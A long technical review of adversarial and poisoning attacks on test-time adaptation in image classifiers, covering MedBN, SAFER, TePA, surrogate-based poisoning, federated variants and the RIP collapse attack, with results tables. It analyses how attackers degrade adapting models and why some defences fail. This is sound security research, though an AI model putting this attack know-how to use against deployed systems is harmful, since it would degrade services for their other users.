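The third defence uses only training statistics in the last few normalisation layers, where the attack has most of its effect. Applying this to as many as 16 layers lowered accuracy by about two points. With 20 malicious pictures, combining it with blending cut the attack's success rate on the ordinary ResNet-50 from 100% to about 50%, with almost no loss of accuracy. With 40, the reduction was only about 20 points. The paper acknowledges that choosing τ and the number of layers is difficult because the operator doesn't know what kind of corruption will arrive.

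### How the median limits the attacker

Blending shrinks the attacker's influence on the mean by a fixed factor, so a more extreme input can make up for it. Park and colleagues instead replace the mean with the median, the middle value when all the activations are put in order. Their method, median batch normalisation (MedBN), computes

$$\eta = \operatorname{median}(x), \qquad \rho^2 = \operatorname{mean}\big((x-\eta)^2\big), \qquad \hat{x} = \frac{x-\eta}{\sqrt{\rho^2+\epsilon}}$$

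for each channel. It needs no retraining and works with any TTA method that recomputes batch normalisation statistics.

A single extreme value can shift a mean by any amount, but the median stays between the smallest and largest benign values as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious.

In the earlier batch of 190 benign activations (mean 0, variance 1) and ten malicious activations of 20, the malicious values raised the mean from 0 to 1. Because they occupy the top ten places in the ordering, the median is roughly the 100th of the 190 benign values. If the benign values are normally distributed, the median is about 0.07, and it would be the same if the malicious activations were 20 million.

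This limit loosens as the attacker's share of the batch grows. By the same calculation, the median moves to about 0.14 when 10% of the batch is malicious, to 0.32 at 20% and to 0.97 at 40%. When the malicious share is close to half, the median is still bounded, but the bound offers little protection.

### The variance is still an average

MedBN's other statistic, ρ², is the mean of the squared deviations, and a few extreme values can still move it without limit. In the example,

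$$\rho^2 \approx \frac{190\times(1+0.07^2) + 10\times 19.93^2}{200} \approx 20.8$$

so ρ is about 4.56, slightly more than the 4.47 under ordinary batch normalisation. Benign activations of 0, 1 and 2 become −0.02, 0.20 and 0.42. The differences between them have shrunk by more than a factor of four, just as they did without the defence. The improvement is in the centring. About 47% of the benign activations remain positive and pass through a step that removes negative values, compared with 16% before. An attacker who uses still larger values can nonetheless push every benign activation in the channel close to zero.

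The derivative used earlier to describe a targeted attack also changes. Moving a malicious value that is not itself the median leaves the median where it was, so the term for the shift in the centre disappears:

$$\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{z_t z_i}{n\rho}$$

With MedBN, the attacker can scale the victim's activation up or down, but can change its sign only through the small movement of the median. Only targeted attacks depend on changing the sign, so MedBN should be more effective against them than against indiscriminate attacks.

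Park and colleagues also tried to close this gap by replacing ρ with the median absolute deviation, the middle value of the distances |x − η|. In the example, the ten malicious activations would raise it only from 0.67 to about 0.72, however extreme they were. With recomputed statistics, this variant cut the targeted attack's success rate on CIFAR-10-C to 2.9%, compared with 19.2% for MedBN. But it raised the error on unattacked ImageNet-C pictures from 69.6% to 85.1%. That is higher than the 81.5% error the indiscriminate attack caused with ordinary batch normalisation.

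Part of that loss may come from a mismatch in scale. For normally distributed data, the median absolute deviation is about two thirds of the standard deviation. The paper's formula does not correct for this, so later layers would receive activations about one and a half times as large as those they were trained on. The paper does not test a corrected version.

### Results by attack and adaptation method

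The main tests used the most severe level of corruption and batches of 200, with 40 malicious pictures on the CIFAR benchmarks and 20 on ImageNet-C. Park and colleagues tested seven adaptation methods, and the table gives the targeted attack's success rate in per cent for five of them.

| Adaptation method | CIFAR-10-C, mean | CIFAR-10-C, MedBN | ImageNet-C, mean | ImageNet-C, MedBN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
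| Recomputed statistics only | 83.9 | 19.2 | 97.8 | 0.4 |
| TENT | 72.4 | 18.4 | 91.5 | 0.4 |
| ETA | 75.1 | 18.0 | 94.5 | 0.4 |
| Running average of statistics | 18.2 | 8.7 | 11.0 | 0.3 |
| Wu and colleagues' blended statistics | 33.9 | 8.8 | 32.2 | 1.1 |

On ImageNet-C, MedBN almost eliminates the targeted attack. On CIFAR-10-C, the attacker still succeeds in nearly one trial in five under the first three methods. A plain running average, in which each new batch has a weight of 20%, does about as well there as MedBN with recomputed statistics, and combining MedBN with the running average works better than either alone. With MedBN and recomputed statistics, the attacker's success rate on CIFAR-10-C rose from 7.1% with ten malicious pictures to 38.3% with 80, while on CIFAR-100-C it stayed below 5%.

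The indiscriminate attack leaves a less even picture. These are error rates on benign pictures, in per cent, with recomputed statistics.

| Benchmark | Mean, no attack | Mean, attacked | MedBN, no attack | MedBN, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 14.9 | 31.0 | 15.2 | 22.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40.1 | 59.8 | 40.8 | 48.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 66.6 | 81.5 | 69.6 | 69.7 |

On the two CIFAR benchmarks, the attack still does about 40% of the damage it did without MedBN, which is consistent with the variance remaining open to attack. On ImageNet-C it does almost no damage, though the attacker had half as many images there. Without an attack, MedBN lowers accuracy by less than one point on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about three points on ImageNet-C.

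When the attacker poisoned every batch instead of a single one, TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 28.1% to 35.7% with the mean and from 20.3% to 25.8% with MedBN. Something in the set-up other than harm building up in the weights must explain part of this increase, because the error with recomputed statistics also rose, from 31.0% to 35.3%, and that method carries nothing from one batch to the next.

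MedBN also worked when the model had to label every pixel of a street scene. With one malicious picture in a batch of three, the attacker changed the label of a chosen pixel in 69.2% of trials under ordinary batch normalisation and in none under MedBN.

All these attacks were probably weaker than they could have been. With ten malicious pictures on CIFAR-100-C and ordinary batch normalisation, Wu and colleagues succeeded in 46.8% of trials. Park and colleagues later succeeded in only 16.8%, even though they used more severe corruption, which usually helps the attacker.

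### Attackers who know about the defence

The attacker in these tests knew that the system used MedBN, and computed medians when preparing the malicious pictures. Park and colleagues also tested two variants, both using a targeted attack on TENT. An attacker with only the initial weights succeeded against MedBN in 11.2% of trials, compared with 18.4% for one with the current weights.

The other variant, which was meant to adapt to the defence, added a penalty to the attacker's loss that kept the median of the malicious activations close to that of the benign ones. This attacker succeeded in only 7.5% of trials, less than half the rate of the plain attack. An attack designed around a defence should do at least as well as one that isn't, so the result is stronger evidence of a poorly chosen penalty than of MedBN's robustness. The penalty restricts what the attacker can submit and does nothing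 to exploit the variance.

A newer paper, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, casts more doubt on the defence. Its attacker wants the model to give a chosen label to any picture that carries a chosen pattern, and succeeds about 80% of the time against MedBN. The paper attributes MedBN's apparent strength mainly to gradient masking. The derivative of the median is zero for almost every input, so an attacker who optimises against MedBN gets little guidance on how to change the pictures. The paper's attacker avoids this problem by preparing the inputs on the original model with ordinary batch normalisation and then submitting them to the protected system.

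The 80% is not directly comparable with the 18.4%, because the victim's picture carries the attacker's pattern in the first case, whereas Park and colleagues left the picture unaltered. Still, the 80% is a reason to distrust low success rates for attacks optimised through the median. A useful check would be to prepare the Distribution Invading Attack on an ordinary model and replay it against MedBN.

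### When half or all of the inputs are malicious

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, compared MedBN with their own defence, SAFER, which changes the prediction that the system learns from and leaves the statistics alone. SAFER makes four randomly altered copies of each picture, all blurred or stripped of fine detail, because small adversarial changes tend to lie in that detail. The network processes the original and the four copies, and SAFER measures how well each version's internal features correlate with those of the others. It discards the version that agrees least and averages the remaining predictions, giving more weight to versions that agree more. TENT then minimises the entropy of this averaged prediction. Processing five versions makes each step take several times as much computation.

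Their attacker alters the pictures that the model has to classify by at most 8/255 of the brightness range, using a surrogate model trained on similar data. The paper calls this black-box, but it is grey-box in the terms used here. The attacker alters none, half or all of the pictures in each batch of 64. The table shows percentage accuracy on PACS, a benchmark of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, averaged over the four styles.

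| Method | No attack | Half altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 80.1 | 58.6 | 37.6 |
| Frozen, adversarially trained | 58.1 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| TENT | 85.3 | 53.1 | 27.8 |
| TENT with MedBN | 83.8 | 52.9 | 25.0 |
| TENT with JPEG compression | 84.6 | 80.1 | 75.8 |
| TENT with SAFER | 84.5 | 80.5 | 79.5 |

MedBN makes no useful difference here, but it was not designed for this situation. Its guarantee requires malicious inputs to be a minority, and no choice of statistics can undo an alteration to the victim's own picture. Little of the harm seems to spread between pictures. If TENT's accuracy stayed at 85.3% on the unaltered half of a mixed batch and at 27.8% on the altered half, the average would be 56.6%, only 3.5 points above the measured 53.1%. Most of the damage is therefore ordinary evasion. The study reports a single accuracy for both halves, so it does not show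 how well SAFER protects users whose pictures are untouched.

Compressing each picture as a JPEG before adaptation does nearly as well as SAFER when half the pictures are altered, but SAFER's advantage is clearer when all of them are. The amount of accuracy lost by using SAFER when there is no attack also varies. On OfficeHome, a benchmark of household and office objects, SAFER lowered TENT's average accuracy from 63.2% to 59.5% without an attack, but raised it from 9.5% to 51.7% when every picture was altered. The adversarially trained model is almost unaffected by the attack, but on unaltered PACS pictures it is 22 points less accurate than the ordinary frozen model.

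Koziak and Guo also tested an attacker who knew about SAFER. This attacker optimised the pictures against the deployed predictor, averaging the gradient over freshly drawn random alterations. On the paintings in PACS, accuracy fell to between 13 and 18% with one random draw per step, and to 6 or 7% with eight. SAFER's accuracy had been about 73% when the pictures were prepared on the surrogate. Because the attacker both knew the defence and worked on the deployed model instead of a surrogate, the test does not isolate the effect of knowing the defence.

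## Poisoning without seeing the current weights or other users' inputs

An ordinary user of an online classifier can raise the error rate for everyone by submitting inputs that make the model worse when it adapts to them. Unlike a white-box attacker, this user doesn't need to see the model's current weights or other users' images. Two research groups have tested how much damage this does, and they disagree about how worried operators should be.

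### Preparing inputs on a surrogate

Cong and colleagues call their attack TePA, for test-time poisoning attack. The attacker knows which adaptation method the target system uses and has images similar to the system's training data, but doesn't know the system's architecture or weights and never looks at its predictions. The attacker trains a surrogate model on those images, uses it to craft malicious inputs, and submits them to the target. To attack TENT and RPL, the researchers trained a surrogate with the VGG-11 architecture, an older type of network, on downsized ImageNet images. The targets were residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

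How the attacker makes a poisoned picture depends on what the target learns from. TTT learns from its rotation task, so the attacker alters a picture until the surrogate misjudges its rotation in all four orientations. The loss on that task is close to zero for a benign picture and around 1.5 for a poisoned one, so the poisoned picture causes a much larger gradient step. Against TENT and RPL, the attacker maximises the entropy of the surrogate's prediction. In these three cases, no pixel changes by more than 32/255 of the brightness range, and the attacker randomly resizes the picture during the search so that the result relies less on the particular surrogate.

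Cong and colleagues attack DUA, which only updates a running average of batch statistics, by adding random Gaussian noise to an image. The attack needs no surrogate model or optimisation.

### Why ten noisy pictures can be enough

In the paper's most striking result, ten poisoned inputs cut a classifier's accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-100 images from 76.20% to 41.83%. The introduction attributes this drop to TTT, but the detailed results show that the target was a ResNet-50 using DUA. The version of that network built for TTT had an accuracy of only 65.20% before poisoning.

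DUA's update rule explains why so few inputs are enough. With the settings in these experiments, the running mean after picture t is

$$\hat{\mu}_t = (1-m_t)\,\hat{\mu}_{t-1} + m_t\,\mu_t, \qquad m_t = 0.1\times 0.94^t + 0.005$$

where μ_t is the mean for that picture, computed over 64 randomly altered copies of it. The first picture has a weight of 9.9% and the tenth a weight of 5.9%. Multiplying the ten factors (1 − m_t) gives 0.45, so ten noisy pictures supply 55% of the running mean and the training data only 45%. The variance follows the same rule.

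The same rule makes the attack much weaker later. After 500 benign pictures, each new picture has a weight of about 0.5%, so ten noisy ones would supply only 5% of the average. The attacker would need about 160 to reach 55%. The ten-input result therefore depends on the attacker's pictures being the first the system adapts to.

With TTT on a ResNet-18, accuracy on CIFAR-10 pictures with severe glass blur fell from about 64% to 30.9% after 50 poisoned inputs and 27.0% after 100. Cong and colleagues attribute TTT's weakness to the number of weights it changes, since it updates the whole feature extractor while the other methods adjust only the batch normalisation layers. Those methods required more poisoned inputs. After 40 batches of 200 poisoned pictures, or 8,000 in total, TENT lost 12.5 percentage points of accuracy on fog and 15.2 on reduced contrast, and RPL lost 7.7 and 10.1.

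### How long the harm lasts

Cong and colleagues measured lasting harm by testing each poisoned model on 1,000 benign images. Adapting to these images could have repaired the model, so the researchers restored the poisoned state after each prediction or, for DUA, froze the model during the test. The results therefore show how the model would perform for the next user after the attacker has stopped.

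The harm outlasts the poisoned inputs because the system keeps the values they changed: the shared layers in TTT, the scales and shifts in TENT and RPL, and the running statistics in DUA. Benign inputs change the same values, so they gradually undo the damage. In DUA, after 500 benign images weighted at 0.5% each, everything earlier makes up about 8% of the running statistics.

The experiments fit this calculation. On glass blur, where the frozen model scores 58.1%, a ResNet-18 using DUA reached 66.6% accuracy after 50 poisoned pictures followed by 500 benign ones, and 66.2% after 500 poisoned pictures followed by 500 benign ones. With only 20 poisoned pictures followed by 100 benign ones, accuracy was 64.5%. It fell to 44.4% when the 500 benign pictures came before the 500 poisoned ones. The other three methods also recovered, and Cong and colleagues call recovery inevitable for their attacks.

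An attacker who wants lasting damage must therefore keep submitting poison. In a mixed stream of 100 inputs to TTT, accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 pictures was 93.4% with no poison, 88.5% when half the inputs were poisoned, and 86.6% when 80% were. Accuracy on blurred pictures fell much further under an uninterrupted run of poison, partly because blurred pictures are harder to classify.

Benign traffic before the attack protected TTT only slightly. Two hundred poisoned inputs lowered its accuracy on glass blur by 37.7 points when they came first, and by 32.8 points when they followed 5,000 benign images.

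### Four defences against TePA

Cong and colleagues tested four defences on a ResNet-18 that used TTT, with 100 poisoned inputs and foggy test pictures. Three of them process each picture before the model adapts to it, and all three failed to stop the decline in accuracy:

- Reducing the colour depth to four bits or two bits per channel. Four bits leave 16 brightness levels spaced 17/255 apart, so a change of 32/255 can survive the rounding.
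- Resizing the picture at random and padding its edges.
- Compressing it as a JPEG at quality 90, 50 or 10. Lower quality also made the model less accurate.

The JPEG result seems to contradict Koziak and Guo, who found compression almost as good as their own defence. Their attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255, a quarter of TePA's limit, and most of the harm in their experiments came from ordinary evasion. Compression may remove small changes but leave larger ones largely intact.

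With the fourth defence, adversarial training on poisoned pictures, 100 poisoned inputs no longer lowered the network's accuracy. However, the network became less accurate overall, and each pass through the training data took about 13 times as long. Cong and colleagues list all four defences as ineffective, but their results support this only for the other three.

### Stricter conditions for a realistic attack

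*On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, by Su, Li and colleagues (2025), argues that earlier tests overstated the danger because they assumed too powerful an attacker. In its threat model, the attacker knows the architecture and the initial weights, perhaps from a public download, but not the current weights. The attacker also cannot see other users' inputs and must attack while the system is serving them, without taking over the whole input stream. Every query counts towards the attacker's budget, because repeated queries from one user could raise an alarm.

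The white-box attack on a shared batch uses the current weights and other users' inputs, so it falls outside this setting. Su and colleagues exclude TePA because its poison arrives before normal use begins. That is true of the tests where TePA had its largest effects, but Cong and colleagues also tested streams that mix poisoned and normal inputs. TePA's attacker is also more restricted in one respect, because they don't know the target's initial weights.

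Su and colleagues' formal description puts benign and poisoned images in the same batch, but their appendix describes placing poisoned batches between benign ones. With separate batches, the attacker can't distort the statistics that the system computes for a victim's batch, so any harm has to come from lasting changes to the model.

### Learning a surrogate from the attacker's own queries

The initial weights become less useful as the target adapts. Su and colleagues therefore have the attacker keep a surrogate up to date, starting from the public weights. Each time the target answers a poisoned batch, the attacker trains the surrogate to give the same probabilities. If p is the target's prediction and q the surrogate's, the loss is

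$$L_{\text{dist}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) + \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_c p_c \log\frac{p_c}{q_c}$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two predictions agree and grows as they differ. If the target gives "cat" and "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the surrogate gives 0.6 and 0.4, the loss is about 0.27. The attacker takes ten gradient steps to reduce the loss, then uses the surrogate to prepare the next poisoned batch.

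The attacker adjusts each picture 40 times on the surrogate and sends the target only the finished picture. But the method requires the target to return its full set of probabilities. A service that returned only the top class would reveal much less, and the paper doesn't test that case.

### Why poisoned inputs must resemble benign ones internally

The attacker wants the model to misclassify other people's pictures but can experiment only with their own pictures. They could alter half of these so that the surrogate misclassifies the other half. According to Su and colleagues, this mostly finds alterations that distort the statistics of the batch that both halves share, which help little when the victims' pictures arrive in another batch.

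The attackers alter each picture until the surrogate model misclassifies it. This alone is evasion, but it can harm other users only if the target model also learns something from the altered picture that affects how it classifies ordinary ones.

An attacker might alter a picture of a cat so that the model predicts "dog", and the system then trains on that prediction. The update can affect other cats if the early and middle layers still respond to the altered picture as they would to any other cat, because it links those responses to "dog". If the alteration produces responses that ordinary pictures never produce, the update mostly changes how the model treats altered pictures.

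Su and colleagues therefore penalise differences between the poisoned picture and its original at each intermediate layer. They summarise a layer's activations across the picture by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and compare the two versions:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathcal{N}(\mu_l,\Sigma_l)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(\tilde{\mu}_l,\tilde{\Sigma}_l)\big)$$

Here L is the number of layers, 𝒩 is a normal distribution, and the tildes mark the poisoned version. The penalty leaves out the final features, which must change for the model to give a wrong answer. During the search, each layer's penalty weight grows as long as the two versions differ.

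The paper justifies this with a result from learning theory. If poisoned and benign pictures have the same distribution, an attack that works on one should carry over to the other. The two distributions can't be identical, though, because the model would then classify poisoned pictures as well as benign ones. The penalty makes them similar only in some respects, and experiments are needed to show whether that is enough.

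### Uncertain poison and confident poison

TePA's attack on TENT makes the model as uncertain as possible. With ten classes, this means pushing every probability towards 10%, so the correct class may still come out slightly ahead. Su and colleagues' high-entropy attack prevents this by pushing the prediction towards a target of zero for the true class and 1/9 for each of the others. At this target, the predicted class is wrong and the entropy is 2.20 nats, close to the maximum of 2.30.

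Su and colleagues attribute the attack's strength to the large gradients that uncertain predictions cause. However, the gradient of the entropy is zero when a prediction matches the target exactly. The attack must therefore work through images whose predictions fall somewhat short of the target, so that one of the wrong classes has a small lead, which TENT then increases.

An entropy filter can discard such uncertain inputs, so the researchers also designed a low-entropy attack, which makes the model confident in a wrong class. If the attacker only maximises the loss on the true label, many pictures end up in the same wrong class. The model may then collapse, or a method that favours varied predictions, such as EATA or ROID, may give those pictures little weight. The low-entropy attack avoids this by assigning each true class its own wrong class. It chooses these pairs from a running record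 of the model's confusions, so each picture moves towards a class that the model already tends to confuse with the true one.

The table shows how much the surrogate and the feature penalty contribute, measured by TENT's error (%) on benign CIFAR-10-C images. Without an attack, the error is 19.7%.

| Model used to prepare the poison | Feature penalty | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|
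| Initial weights | No | 19.3 | 63.0 |
| Initial weights | Yes | 38.1 | 37.3 |
| Surrogate | No | 20.2 | 72.8 |
| Surrogate | Yes | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Current weights | No | 25.1 | 72.0 |
| Current weights | Yes | 56.8 | 73.6 |

Attacks that use the surrogate work almost as well as those that use the current weights, so hiding the current weights gives TENT little protection. The low-entropy attack has almost no effect without the feature penalty, which supports the reasoning about resemblance. The high-entropy attack on TENT works almost as well without the penalty, and when the attacker uses the initial weights, the penalty makes it much weaker. Against EATA, the penalty strengthens both attacks when the attacker uses the surrogate.

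### Results on CIFAR-10-C

In the main experiments, half the inputs were poisoned and the model went through all 15 corruptions at the highest severity. Su and colleagues report the error on benign inputs, which they call the attack success rate. The frozen model's error is 43.8%. The table gives error rates in per cent and includes TePA, adapted to the stricter rules, and two methods not covered so far. TTAC aligns the model's features with those from training, and SAR minimises entropy while favouring weights for which small changes have little effect.

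| Adaptation method | No attack | TePA | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | 19.7 | 33.8 | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| RPL | 21.0 | 22.4 | 52.0 | 72.4 |
| EATA | 18.0 | 23.4 | 45.2 | 29.7 |
| TTAC | 17.4 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 18.7 |
| SAR | 18.9 | 19.5 | 26.8 | 24.6 |
| CoTTA | 16.5 | 16.6 | 18.1 | 17.5 |
| ROID | 16.4 | 18.8 | 19.1 | 17.0 |

Under the high-entropy attack, TENT makes far more errors than the frozen model. EATA's entropy filter blocks much of that attack, but poisoned inputs that the model classifies confidently pass the filter and raise EATA's error from 18.0% to 45.2%, slightly worse than the frozen model. CoTTA and ROID lose less than three percentage points of accuracy under either attack.

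These figures assume that the attacker supplies half of the inputs, which few attackers could do on a busy service. With a 10% share, the high-entropy attack raised TENT's error to 39.2%, enough to cancel most of the benefit of adapting, and with 20% it raised the error to 62.2%. The low-entropy attack on EATA needs a larger share, since it raised the error to only 22.2% with 10% of the inputs and 28.3% with 20%.

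The attacker could also change each pixel by up to 0.3 of the brightness range (about 77/255), more than twice TePA's limit. Su and colleagues suggest that people might still overlook the changes because the images are already badly corrupted, but didn't test this with human reviewers.

### Which protections work

To find out what protects the more robust methods, Su and colleagues started with plain entropy minimisation and added protections one by one. These are the percentage error rates on benign CIFAR-10-C inputs.

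| Protections | Low-entropy attack | High-entropy attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 73.9 |
| Entropy filter | 46.2 | 35.9 |
| Filter and augmentation | 24.0 | 20.1 |
| Filter, augmentation and slow teacher | 20.2 | 19.8 |
| Random restoration only | 29.7 | 50.7 |
| All four | 20.4 | 20.3 |

The filter skips every input whose entropy exceeds 0.05 ln K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, the limit is 0.115 nats, so an input passes only if the model gives its top class a probability of about 98% or higher. The filter more than halves the error under the high-entropy attack but hardly changes it under the low-entropy attack, whose poisoned inputs are designed to produce confident predictions.

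Augmentation here means training the model to give consistent predictions for an image and randomly altered copies of it, like those used in CoTTA. The attacker tuned the poison to one exact image, so random alterations can weaken its effect. Adding augmentation to the filter cuts the error by 22 points under the low-entropy attack and 16 points under the high-entropy attack.

The slow teacher, with a smoothing factor of 0.999, lowers the error by another 3.8 and 0.3 points. It was added last, when little damage was left to prevent, so the table doesn't show how well it would work alone. Random restoration, at the same rate as in CoTTA, does better than the filter against the low-entropy attack when each is used alone, but it adds nothing to the other three.

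The ablation does not report each protected model's error without an attack. An error of 19.8% under attack is about the same as unprotected TENT's 19.7% without one, but it could still be a few points above the protected model's own error without an attack. CoTTA, which has a similar teacher and augmentation, has an error of 16.5% when it is not attacked.

The attacker also did not try to get around augmentation, for example by preparing poison that survives random alterations. Such poison, prepared on the deployed model, defeated Koziak and Guo's augmentation-based defence. Augmentation can even become a weakness when the attacker resubmits images the model got wrong, as in the attack by Hoang and colleagues.

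### Is adaptation more robust than believed?

Su and colleagues conclude that TTA methods are more robust than earlier work suggested. Their results support this for CoTTA and ROID on CIFAR-10-C but suggest the opposite for TENT and RPL, which an attacker can make much worse than a frozen model without ever seeing the current weights or anyone else's inputs.

Part of the apparent robustness comes from testing old attacks under conditions they were not designed for. Under the stricter rules, the adapted version of Wu and colleagues' attack raised TENT's error only from 19.7% to 26.0%. Wu and colleagues' attack was also weaker when Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, withheld the true labels from the attacker. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, it raised TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C from 19.7% to 33.6% using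 true labels, but only to 20.7% using predicted labels.

They then designed an attack that needs no labels. It changes each pixel by at most 8/255 to create malicious images that disrupt how the model's final features cluster by class. The attack raised TENT's error to 38.0%, or 36.0% when the attacker had only the initial weights. EATA's filter gave little protection because most of the malicious images had low entropy. The attack also stayed largely effective against MedBN when the attacker prepared the images with ordinary batch normalisation.

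Rifat and colleagues' attack does not meet Su and colleagues' conditions, because the attacker reads the other images in the batch. It still shows that one attack's failure under stricter conditions is weak evidence of what a better-designed attack could do.

CoTTA's near-immunity also depends on the benchmark. On ImageNet-C, Su and colleagues tried a standard attack that maximises the loss on the poisoned images. When the attacker concentrated the poisoned images in a short period, CoTTA's error rose from 62.5% to 72.4%. This is still below the frozen model's 82.0%, but the increase is much larger than any on CIFAR-10-C.

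*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) adapted Su and colleagues' attack to federated learning, in which many devices update their own copies of a model and a server combines the updates. Five of the ten devices were malicious, and each poisoned half of its inputs. When the server combined updates in the standard way, the honest devices' accuracy on CIFAR-10-C fell from 81.2% to 78.0% with TENT and from 81.6% to 74.8% with CoTTA. On CIFAR-100-C, it fell from 68.1% to 55.2% with TENT and from 65.9% to 50.7% with CoTTA.

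Iftee and colleagues suggest that CoTTA lost more accuracy because it updates more parameters, but their control runs cast doubt on this. The devices shared no updates in those runs, so the attack should not have affected the honest devices. Their accuracy still fell by 3.3 points on CIFAR-10-C and 4.5 on CIFAR-100-C with CoTTA, and by 0.1 and 1.4 points with TENT. When these drops are subtracted, both methods lose just over three points on CIFAR-10-C and about 11 on CIFAR-100-C. CoTTA is not immune in this setting, but the experiment doesn't show that it is more vulnerable than TENT.

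A longer attack might also do more damage to CoTTA. CIFAR-10-C has 150,000 images at the highest severity, or 750 batches of 200. With a smoothing factor of 0.999, the original weights would still make up about 47% of the teacher after 750 updates. A test of this length therefore shows that CoTTA deteriorates slowly, but can't show how much worse it would get if the attacker continued for months.

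## Collapsing a model by resubmitting images it got wrong

Hoang and colleagues designed an attack called Reusing of Incorrect Predictions (RIP), which can damage an adapting classifier by repeatedly resubmitting unaltered images that the model has misclassified. The attacker needs to know the images' true labels and see the class the model predicts for each submission. The attacker doesn't need the model's probabilities, so a service that hides them is still vulnerable.

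The attacker picks a victim class, say "dog", and submits pictures of dogs. Whenever the model misclassifies one, the attacker keeps it and includes it in later batches. The collection grows as the model gets worse at recognising dogs.

### How a wrong label moves the boundary

Suppose the model labels a noisy photograph of a dog as a cat. A system that trains on pseudo-labels then treats "cat" as the correct answer. Many such systems also train the model to give the same label to randomly altered copies of the photograph, such as tilted or recoloured ones. Mild changes like these don't alter what the picture shows, so the extra training is useful when the label is correct, but here it teaches the model to label a range of similar dog pictures as cats.

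Some of the copies look more like typical dogs to the model than the original did. Training on them moves the boundary between the two classes further into the dog class, so the model misclassifies other dog pictures that it used to get right. The attacker finds these in the next round and resubmits them too. In the experiments, predictions for the victim class shifted towards the class the model already confused it with most.

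### Collapse in a model with two classes

The aim of RIP is to make the model collapse. The formal definition comes from Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*. A model has collapsed if there is some set of classes S for which

$$\Pr(Y_t \in S) > 0 \quad\text{while}\quad \Pr(\hat{Y}_t \in S) \to 0$$

where Y_t is the true label at step t and Ŷ_t is the prediction. In other words, pictures from these classes keep arriving, but the model stops predicting them. This covers more than a model that gives the same answer to everything. An ImageNet model that loses one of its 1,000 classes also qualifies.

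Both papers study collapse in a toy classifier whose inputs are single numbers from two classes, each with a bell-shaped distribution. The classifier stores an estimated mean and variance for each class and gives each new number the label that makes it more likely. It then updates its estimates from the numbers it has just labelled. For the mean of class 0, the update is

$$\hat{\mu}_0 \leftarrow (1-r)\,\hat{\mu}_0 + r\,m_0$$

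where m₀ is the average of the inputs labelled 0, and r is the weight of the new data.

The earlier paper simulates random labelling errors. Let e be the share of inputs labelled 0 that really belong to class 1. Then m₀ drifts towards μ₁ and settles at about (1 − e)μ₀ + eμ₁, which is a distance of (1 − e)|μ₀ − μ₁| from μ₁. If e stays at 10%, m₀ moves a tenth of the way to μ₁ and stops. The model collapses only if e keeps rising until every input is labelled 0, at which point class 0's estimated distribution covers both classes.

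The RIP paper adds two features to this model: small random noise in the inputs, which stands in for image augmentation, and an attacker who can submit only members of the victim class that the classifier gets wrong. The classes have means of −1 and 2 and a variance of 1, and the simulation runs for 120 steps. With both features, the model ends up giving most inputs the same label. It doesn't collapse with noise and ordinary sampling, and when sampling is selective but there is no noise, the boundary moves but the model still predicts both classes.

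A simplified calculation shows why selective sampling can stall. The victim class is centred on 2, and both variances are held at 1. The boundary starts at 0.5, and the 6.7% of the victim class below it averages 0.06. If the classifier learns only from these inputs, its estimate of the other class's mean drifts from −1 towards 0.06, which moves the boundary towards 1.03. The attacker then has more errors to resubmit, and they lie closer to 2. But each round moves the boundary less than the last, and it settles near 1.39, with about 27% of the victim class misclassified.

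The noise averages zero, so it doesn't add to this pull on the mean. It must act in some other way, such as by widening the estimated variance or moving copies across the boundary. Hoang and colleagues use simulations, not a proof, to support the rule that both conditions must hold.

### Damage to seven adaptation methods

In the main experiments, the attacker submitted 500 batches of 64 images, all with impulse noise (random specks). Hoang and colleagues ran ten trials for each method, with a different victim class in each trial. They measured each class's error every 25 steps, then averaged over classes, steps and trials. Because the average includes the early steps, it understates the final error if the damage keeps growing.

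Four of the methods are new to this report. RMT trains a student and a teacher to agree on altered copies of each image. RoTTA combines a slowly updated teacher with a class-balanced store of recent images. TRIBE uses a teacher, a student and a third copy of the model based on the original weights. PeTTA, from Hoang and colleagues' earlier paper, monitors how far the model's features have moved from their starting point. As they move further, it slows its updates and pulls the model back more strongly.

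The table gives the average class error in per cent, without and with the attack.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 72.9 | 39.4 | 81.6 |
| PeTTA | 33.9 → 47.0 | 36.3 → 46.2 | 74.4 → 81.7 |
| RoTTA | 44.9 → 58.7 | 37.5 → 53.5 | 81.1 → 82.4 |
| ROID | 28.4 → 37.2 | 28.9 → 47.3 | 70.6 → 75.4 |
| TRIBE | 45.4 → 55.0 | 36.1 → 56.9 | 77.4 → 79.8 |
| RMT | 28.7 → 35.0 | 33.7 → 41.6 | 71.8 → 75.0 |
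| EATA | 29.5 → 34.9 | 29.3 → 42.5 | 75.7 → 75.7 |
| CoTTA | 31.1 → 34.2 | 42.6 → 43.8 | 75.2 → 75.9 |

PeTTA was built to prevent collapse, but its error on CIFAR-10-C rises by 13 points, compared with three for the much older CoTTA. On ImageNet-C, most of the increases are small.

The harm extends well beyond the victim class. On CIFAR-100-C, misclassifying every image in one class could raise the average error by at most one point, but the attack raises it by 8 to 21 points for six of the seven methods. All seven end up worse than the frozen model, although CoTTA was already worse without an attack. On CIFAR-10-C, every attacked method still beats the frozen model, which performs very poorly on impulse noise.

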